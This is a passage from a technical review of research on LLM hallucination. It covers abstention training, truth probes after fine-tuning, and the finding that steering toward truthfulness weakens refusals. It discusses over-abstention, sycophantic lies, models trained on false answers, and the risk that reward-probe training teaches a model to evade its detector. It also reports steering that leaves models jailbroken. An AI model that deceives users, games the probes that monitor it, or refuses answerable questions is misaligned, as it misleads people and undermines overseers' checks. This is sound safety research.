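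Such training often goes too far. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 29%. They suggest two reasons.

One problem is that similar questions get opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues compared the last-layer representations of the training questions and found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had a close neighbour (cosine similarity above 0.97) labelled with an ordinary answer. By the one-layer rule for Bergadena and Milan, raising the probability of "I don't know" for one question should also raise it for the other. This would be the same kind of interference, except that the model would wrongly abstain instead of naming the wrong country. The study measured similarity between questions in the original model, not drift. The fixed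 wording around multiple-choice questions may also partly explain why the similarity was so high.

The other reason is that the labels reflect what the model could answer before training, and training can change that. If fine-tuning enables the model to answer a question it used to get wrong, the old label still trains it to abstain. To estimate how common this is, Zhu and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that it already answered with near certainty. This "rehearsal training", as they call it, should teach no new facts. They then measured the probability the model gave to the right letter on all 14,042 questions. The probability had risen for 69% of the 5,175 questions where it started below 0.5.

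That figure overstates the problem. Any increase counts as an improvement, even from 0.20 to 0.21, so a question can improve without becoming known. Of the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or above, only 1,169 improved. Many had little room to improve, but a model that became less certain of everything would show a similar pattern. On TriviaQA, where improvement requires at least one more right answer out of ten, only 12% of the questions below 0.5 improved after the same amount of rehearsal.

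Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, uses rehearsal to filter the data. It drops the wrongly answered questions on which the model improved. It then selects the remaining wrongly answered questions where the model's answers were least certain and labels them "I don't know". It also keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of. The original model then trains on this smaller set. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Almost all the other responses were abstentions. Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, was not in the training data.

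| Model | MMLU: right, wrong | TriviaQA: right, wrong | Natural Questions: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asked to answer | 66.8, 33.1 | 66.8, 33.2 | 40.3, 59.7 |
| Original, told it may abstain | 50.0, 17.0 | 53.9, 20.8 | 31.1, 38.6 |
| Trained on labels from correctness alone | 63.9, 21.6 | 45.4, 13.2 | 17.2, 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3, 9.6 | 43.5, 10.9 | 19.0, 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a cure for over-abstention, but it gave fewer right answers than the simpler labels in seven of their eight comparisons. Its real advantage is fewer wrong answers. Whether that is worth the loss depends on the scoring, and theirs works out as

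score = right − wrong · (right₀ / wrong₀),

where right₀ and wrong₀ are the original model's percentages. On MMLU, one wrong answer cancels two right ones. If the original model answers every question, this is the same as the deduction of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the confidence threshold t set to the model's original accuracy. The simpler labels would come out ahead on MMLU only if a wrong answer cost less than about 0.9 of what a right one earns.

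On Natural Questions, the original model did better by this score when Zhu and colleagues just told it that it could abstain. The excess abstention may be partly due to the training data, in which four of every five examples had "I don't know" as the answer.

Newer work tries to avoid fixed labels or improve them. *KARL* (2026) criticises supervised abstention training because its labels are static and specific to one model, and uses reinforcement learning instead. The reward in reinforcement learning depends on the model's current answers, so it adjusts as the model's abilities change during training. The experiments by Chen and colleagues share this advantage. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) keeps supervised training but chooses its examples from the model's internal beliefs. Those labels would also become outdated if researchers computed them only once, before training.

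### Questions about things that do not exist

Another way around the problem is to train on questions that should remain unanswerable however much the model is fine-tuned. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built a dataset around 676 invented terms that they could not find with three search engines or in a large text collection. Many of the questions combine an invented term with a real one, and the model is trained to explain the real term and say that the other is unknown.

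They tested the dataset in 400 pairs of training runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In each pair, one model trained on about 69,000 ordinary instructions, and in the other run the new questions replaced 13% of them. Everything else was the same. The median differences, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Questions on invented terms | Correct claims in biographies | MMLU |
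|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +25.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The large gains appeared only in one model family and on test questions of the same kind as the training questions. Scores on biographies improved by less than one point, which is weak evidence that the models learned a general ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. An invented term is also an easier case than a real person whose birthplace the model never learned, because nothing about the invented term is familiar.

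The models showed little sign of over-abstention. On questions about real terms, the share of answers that denied knowing the term rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but the models ignored the term less often, so the share of substantive answers rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Scores on a safety test fell in all four models, significantly in the two base models.

Unlike most researchers in this area, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also examined hidden states. They used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into probabilities for the next word. In one example, the prompt began to describe an English singer and songwriter. The false continuation "actor" became probable in the later layers of both the control model and the model trained on invented terms. In the final layer, it became even more probable in the control model, while the other model switched to "musician". The researchers interpret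 this switch as a late correction that suppresses uncertain guesses and leaves stored facts in place. They also report a direction for uncertainty at right angles to those for knowledge and safety.

If this holds up, abstention training could reduce false answers with little change to the representations in the middle layers, where Kaplan and colleagues measured drift. But they compared two fine-tuned models with each other, not each model with its earlier version, so the total drift is unknown.

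### When a wrong guess costs nothing

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, but this training can undo a model's tendency to abstain. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other response received 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining, as it does on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

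After this training, the models rarely abstained. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%, and the other three models ended at 0 or 1%. The four models also abstained on between 1% and 16% of 1,032 factual questions from the SelfAware dataset that have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward "I don't know" for those. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini edit the problems, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. The table compares standard training with this mixture:

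| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

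The losses on the competition problems are larger than the "minimal" loss that Song and colleagues report, though the competition test has only 40 questions, each run eight times. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it abstained reliably. With 50% unanswerable problems, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama. Some of the loss may come from bad labels. When two of the researchers checked 300 of the problems o3-mini had edited, they judged 87% to be properly unanswerable, and their agreement was only moderate. Training on the remaining problems could reward a model for giving up on solvable ones.

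Developers' figures suggest that larger models have the problem too. Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models without such training. But comparing different products can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and both models are now more than a year old. OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA questions, so a reasoning model doesn't have to guess every time.

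Song and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used reinforcement learning, but with opposite effects on abstention. The simplest explanation is that "I don't know" earned as much reward as a right answer in one experiment and as little as a wrong answer in the other. That difference could explain the results without the models having lost the ability to tell which questions they can answer, but Song and colleagues measured only outputs, so they can't rule out such a loss.

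Their claim that the remedy extends to factual questions also needs to be tested on factual questions that have answers. The questions they took from SelfAware were all unanswerable, and their five tests of answerable questions all covered mathematics and related subjects. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question, including which country Milan is in, would get a perfect score on the SelfAware questions and lose no points on the other tests.

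## Does a model's internal signal of truth survive fine-tuning?

Besides training a model to give fewer false answers, developers can use a probe to detect answers that are probably wrong, or steer the hidden states to make true answers more likely. Both methods depend on how one version of the model represents information. If a developer then fine-tunes that version, the probe will still produce scores, but they may no longer mean the same thing.

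The simplest tool of this kind is a truth direction. Researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtract:

t = (average h for true statements) − (average h for false statements).

The product h · t then scores a new statement, and adding a multiple of t to h steers the model. After fine-tuning, the old direction may fail even though one fitted to the fine-tuned model would work, so a study's result can depend on which direction it tested.

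### Simple statements before and after post-training

The best evidence for stability comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with two fine-tuned versions of each. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other was the developer's finished chat model.

They first looked for the parts of the network that matter for a fact. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked the model to label each one TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied one hidden state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. If this made "TRUE" more probable relative to "FALSE", that layer and token carried information about the fact. They averaged the results over many pairs to map the important layers and tokens. In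 Llama, the base model's map correlated with those of its fine-tuned versions at between 0.979 and 0.998. In Mistral, the correlations were at least 0.967, except on one set of statements, where the supervised version labelled most false statements as true.

These correlations overstate how closely the maps agree. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, and the high values are nearly always at the subject, the object and the last token, so two maps will correlate strongly even if they disagree in places. Individual values differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average over 238 pairs of city statements would also hide the loss of a single fact, such as which country Milan is in.

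Patching hidden states from one version of the model into another is more informative. Those from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned versions, but those from the fine-tuned versions often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. They didn't select facts that the model had forgotten, so their results don't show whether patching would restore "Italy" as the answer about Milan.

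They also tested whether truth probes transfer. Each probe trained on five sets of statements and faced a sixth. The table shows its accuracy (%) on the chat models, depending on whether it had trained on the chat model itself or on the base model:

| Statements about | Llama: chat probe | Llama: base probe | Mistral: chat probe | Mistral: base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
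| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The base model's probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the chat model's own probe, and in one case almost 5 points better. It can be better because every probe was tested on a topic it hadn't been trained on. Llama's supervised version gave similar results. Du and colleagues left out Mistral's supervised version because it performed close to chance on these statements, so the comparison lacks the case where transfer was most in doubt.

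Steering transferred too. Let d be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements. The effect of steering them towards "TRUE" is

effect = (d after − d before) / (1 − d before).

If steering raises d from −0.8 to 0.6, for example, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. In each fine-tuned version, the effects of the base model's truth direction and the version's own truth direction differed by at most 0.04. Refusal directions, by contrast, changed considerably.

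This is good evidence that one truth direction survives ordinary post-training. But the researchers chose short, unambiguous statements and gave them to the model to judge. A hallucination detector has to judge the model's own answers, which is harder.

### Why a rotated direction can still work

A probe can keep working after fine-tuning even when the direction it depends on has clearly rotated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, without retraining, to two successors of its base model. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger reasoning model, R1.

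In these successors, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on requests like those used in training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on requests from other sources.

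A linear probe computes w · h + b, so it ignores movement perpendicular to w. If the direction between the two groups rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe still captures a fraction cos θ of the gap between them. For the distilled models, this formula gives 82 to 86%, and the measured fraction was 88 to 98%. A slightly narrower gap has little effect on the ranking unless the scores within each group also spread out. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, which is further evidence that the amount of drift is a poor guide to the harm it causes.

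However, AUROC doesn't show whether a probe's old threshold still works. In the earlier three-vector example, the old probe misclassified B after the rotation, but the scores stayed in the same order, so the AUROC would have been perfect both before and after. A developer who reuses a probe may therefore need to reset its threshold. The accuracies Du and colleagues report depend on a threshold, so they are stronger evidence on this point.

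The probes also measure harmfulness rather than truth. Tsatsos found that they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they partly detect alarming wording. A signal tied to wording may survive fine-tuning more easily than one that depends on what the model knows.

### Outputs became easier to check, hidden states did not

Detectors can also work from outputs alone, for example by checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, compared such detectors with probes. They fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on each of three sets of questions, using LoRA and two variants of it. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 points.

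One of the seven output-based detectors is semantic entropy. The researchers sample ten answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and compute

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly into five meanings, H is about 1.6, and the detector treats the answer as doubtful. The table shows how well this detector and a probe separated wrong answers from right ones, as AUROC before and after fine-tuning with LoRA. NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions, and SQuAD is a reading test in which the answer is in a passage given to the model.

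| Model | Detector | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Semantic entropy | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
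| Qwen 2.5 3B | Probe | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.74 |

Semantic entropy improved in every case, though only slightly for Qwen on NQ-Open. The probes did worse on NQ-Open in all three models, and the two LoRA variants gave the same result. Hu and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, so the drop suggests that the hidden states themselves separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly than before, not that old probes failed to transfer. But each probe was tested on its own model's answers, which changed with fine-tuning, so some of the smaller differences may come from the changed answers rather than the representations.

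Hu and colleagues link the better output-based detection to less varied answers. After fine-tuning, a model's answers to the same question were more uniform in length, so any remaining differences were presumably more likely to reflect real uncertainty. To check whether a shorter style alone had the same effect, they gave the original Llama model examples of short answers in the prompt. Semantic entropy became slightly less accurate on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, which supports their explanation. But on SQuAD its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77, more than half of the gain from LoRA, so the shorter style accounts for some of the improvement there.

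Training all the weights improved semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and question set, so the gain isn't specific to LoRA. Hu and colleagues didn't run probes on the fully fine-tuned models.

Du and colleagues also found a change in outputs without a matching change in internal signals. Post-training is known to change how confident models are, so the team examined "entropy neurons", which sharpen or flatten the output probabilities without changing the order of the candidate answers. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain the change in confidence.

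### Telling the user what they want to hear

A truth direction that works for plain facts may fail to detect other kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

To produce examples, they asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a short biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted this as a sycophantic lie, whether or not the first answer was correct.

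The probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar decline. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in representation space, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage was responsible. Detection was also already weak in the base models.

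The chat model still had the information. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of falsehood together, it performed well on all of them, including sycophancy. A probe trained only on factual statements learns a direction that doesn't cover the other kinds of falsehood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a related finding from reinforcement learning, where probes stayed effective on familiar kinds of data but deception probes got worse on unfamiliar ones.

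Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict whether a probe will transfer. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension alike, although hidden states barely vary along most of them. Their version weights each dimension by how much the test data vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, with an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their weighted cosine is 0.995, because the second axis hardly affects the scores. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between kinds of truth, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This also suggests why the probes in Tsatsos's experiment could survive a large rotation: the direction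 may have turned partly towards dimensions along which the requests barely differ.

A direction that detects falsehoods well isn't necessarily good for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on SimpleQA questions along directions specific to one kind of truth. On average, this raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

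### When a probe recognises the training instead

Fine-tuning can also make a probe look better than it is. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a probe perfectly separated the hidden states of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one within the first three layers. The same procedure on the original models gave AUROCs of only 0.72 to 0.84.

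Comparing two different models could explain why the truth signal looked much clearer after training on falsehoods. In the original model, the same weights processed correct and incorrect answers, so the probe could only use differences in the text. After fine-tuning, the two groups of hidden states came from separate copies of the model, so the probe could use any consistent difference between the copies to tell the groups apart. Zolfaghari checked for this by training two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could also tell these apart almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward.

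Zolfaghari argues that this trace of training is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions had an average cosine below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of copies can differ in its own way, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. The probe also depends more heavily on wording than a signal of truth should, since rewording the questions lowered its AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59, which is hardly better than guessing.

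A better test would use a single fine-tuned model and check whether a probe's output matches the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes earlier work of this kind. When a fine-tuned model answered untruthfully, probes in the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Training a model to give false answers therefore doesn't necessarily remove information about the correct answers from its hidden states.

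### Recall is not the same as truth

Even before fine-tuning, a probe may not measure truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly name it as his birthplace, recalling a real association that doesn't answer the question. When asked where an unknown person was born, the model has nothing to recall and guesses a city.

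To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

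Existing detectors recognised unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, so some detectors did no better than chance. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it had answered wrongly while still answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of test questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

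Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the best-known subjects and 1% of answers about the most obscure. If fine-tuning makes a model forget a fact about a well-known subject, and it places Milan in Greece, for example, its hidden states may look much like those of a successful recall. A detector could then miss the error even if the truth direction hadn't moved. Cheang and colleagues didn't study forgotten facts, so it's unclear how often this happens.

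### Using a frozen copy as the judge

A detector can also supply the reward for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. To build the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search label claims in long answers as supported or not, then trained the probes to predict those labels from Gemma's hidden states.

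Their system has two sets of probes. The monitoring probes find a claim in the model's answer and estimate whether it is false. If they flag it, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The reward probes then score the retraction or correction, and these scores are the reward in reinforcement learning.

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues attached the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a response, the frozen copy reads it, and the probes score the frozen copy's hidden states:

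reward = legibility × relevance × probe(h₀(response)).

Here h₀, which the probe reads, is a hidden state of a frozen copy of the original model. Training can't change h₀ for a given response, so the model can only raise its reward by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly. The trained model's own representations can also drift, but that drift doesn't affect the reward for a given response.

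The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction didn't come from the training alone:

| Source of the reduction | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

These figures also depend on sampling 32 possible corrections each time and using the reward probes to choose the best. Without the corrections in the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without losing points for them.

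The model showed little sign of having simply become vague. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points, and none of nine other benchmark scores changed by more than 1 point. Computing rewards from the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search to evaluate every response.

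The monitoring probes have to run on the trained model, so drift could affect them. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims they flagged in answers with inserted corrections were false, but they caught only 56% of the false claims. The main monitoring probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on the original model, but that test used claims Gemini had already located. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether drift made detection worse.

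In one training run, the reward probes selected successful corrections and retractions about equally well whether they were applied to the original model or the trained one. A developer can therefore use them without keeping both copies in memory. The probes' similar performance could be explained by reinforcement learning causing little drift. In a preliminary check of other models, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had left the hidden states for each request almost unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

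A developer who expects drift could keep the frozen copy for monitoring too, though this requires running a second model. The frozen copy also won't contain new facts that the main model learns during fine-tuning, so a probe on it may well flag correct statements of those facts as false.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate observer model to read the generated text, so changes to the model that wrote it can't alter the representations the probes use. The probes still transfer unevenly to new tasks. When trained on one collection of hallucinations and tested on a second, they had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

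## Does making a model more truthful weaken its refusals?

Steering a model towards true answers can also weaken its refusals, making it more willing to answer harmful requests. Refusal here means declining a harmful request, not admitting ignorance. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) reported this side effect in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They argue that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, carry signals for both hallucination and refusal, so changing one behaviour also changes the other.

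The paper first tests two existing methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. ITI steers attention heads associated with true answers, and TruthX edits hidden states along a learned truthful direction. Both raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, but both also led to more harmful replies on AdvBench (about 500 harmful requests) and StrongReject (about 300). With ITI, the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models gave harmful replies to 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, respectively. The paper doesn't give these models' rates without ITI, so we can't tell how much of this ITI caused.

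### The steering curve

To vary the strength of the steering, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a direction towards hallucination, and they pushed the model the opposite way:

| Strength of push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
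| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength 2, accuracy is 1.2 points higher than without steering, and the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench is 1.4 points higher. The next step raises accuracy by another 4.6 points and harmful replies by almost 26. A developer could stop at strength 2, but would gain very little. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so 1.2 points is at most ten of them, and strength 1 lowered the score. Every setting that clearly improved accuracy also greatly reduced refusals.

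The trade-off may still be avoidable, because the researchers didn't choose the direction to spare refusals. A direction learned from wrong answers may include anything those answers have in common, such as how readily the model engages with a question. Another direction might improve accuracy without this component. The strongest pushes may also have damaged the model more generally, since some sample replies open with garbled words such as "I'm't". Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a control experiment with an equally strong push in a random direction. Such a control would show how much of the loss is specific to truthfulness.

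### How they scored the heads

To find out which heads matter, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one head at a time while the model processed an answer, and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell:

drop(y) = log P(y) − log P₋ₕ(y),

where P₋ₕ is the probability without head h. The head's score compares the drops for a wrong and a right answer:

C = drop(wrong) − drop(right).

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, then C is 0.4 and the head supports the wrong answer. A negative C means the head supports the right answer. For refusals, the researchers compared a refusal with a harmful reply in the same way.

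The researchers scored the model's attention heads before and after steering it towards truth. In the original model, the heads that supported wrong answers were most active in the middle and later layers. Steering reduced their influence and strengthened heads that supported right answers. It also weakened heads that supported refusals, some of which had also supported wrong answers. When the researchers intervened on the 20 heads with the greatest overlap between these two roles, harmful replies increased.

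The researchers tested that intervention only on harmful requests, so it shows that these heads matter for refusal but not that they also cause false answers. The overlap could simply come from the test format. In both tests, the model chose between answers labelled A and B, so any head that helps pick a letter could score highly on both. Some overlap would also occur by chance, since two unrelated lists of 100 from Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

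The choice of prompts also made this result more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues located the refusal heads using 157 StrongReject requests on which steering had already made the model comply, so steering had very likely weakened heads that support refusal on those requests. A fairer test would include requests that the steered model still refused.

### Does the trade-off appear elsewhere?

There seems to be no direct replication yet. The closest independent test, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering against hallucination changed the rate of harmful replies by only 0.8 percentage points (a root-mean-square average, in which increases and decreases don't cancel). Refusal changed least of the six kinds of behaviour tested for side effects. Accuracy on everyday moral dilemmas changed by 6.9 points.

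However, Siu and colleagues had discarded any steering setting that changed the model's outputs on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. This limit probably excluded steering as strong as in the earlier experiment, where it broke refusals. The limit may also have reduced the benefits, since steering barely reduced invented answers in Gemma and Qwen. When the researchers replaced the limit with a rule that applied steering only to certain prompts, steering Llama to stay faithful to a given text left it "partially jailbroken". The two studies therefore agree more closely than the 0.8-point average suggests.

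*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that four chat models steered to stop refusing harmless requests still refused most plain harmful ones, but consistently became less robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Testing only plain harmful requests can therefore miss damage, and the 2.2% on AdvBench at strength 2 could similarly understate it.

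*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that truthfulness and refusal can instead increase together. The paper identified a small set of neurons, usually less than 0.1% of those in the feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts false answers. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, turning these neurons down generally reduced compliance with harmful requests, and turning them up increased it. The models' tendency to accept false premises and give in to a user's objections changed in the same way, though the effects did not always grow steadily with the strength of the intervention.

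Different definitions of truthfulness may explain the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues define it partly as not needlessly withholding harmless information. Gao and colleagues treat hallucination as a kind of over-compliance, in which the model answers because the user expects an answer. If so, making a model more forthcoming could weaken its refusals, while making it more reluctant to guess could strengthen them. No one seems to have tested both interventions on the same model.

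The evidence for a shared mechanism is also incomplete in the second case. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested whether their hallucination detector worked on other datasets but didn't directly measure whether the same neurons matter for different tasks.

### Fine-tuning on commonsense questions

The fine-tuning experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues aimed to teach two models to answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, whereas steering deliberately pushes a model towards truth. The table includes the researchers' own method, which tries to protect refusals during training. The TruthfulQA scores in the table come from a multiple-choice version of the test, so they aren't comparable with those in the steering experiment.

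| Model | Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 45.8% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary SFT | 59.2% | 34.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT with LoRA | 80.8% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal-preserving | 82.7% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 74.8% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
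| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary SFT | 77.7% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT with LoRA | 85.0% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusal-preserving | 85.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Ordinary SFT raised Llama's rate of harmful replies on AdvBench to 9.2% but barely changed its TruthfulQA score, so this result can't show that training for accuracy weakens refusals. Refusals can apparently change while truthfulness stays about the same, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that post-training altered refusal directions much more than truth directions.

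Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning improves performance by weakening hallucination heads, and that this also weakens refusals, which depend on some of the same heads. If that were the main cause, the models that improve most on the task should also lose the most refusals. But in Llama, LoRA raised the CommonsenseQA score by 35 points, compared with 13 for ordinary SFT, and led to far fewer harmful replies than SFT did.

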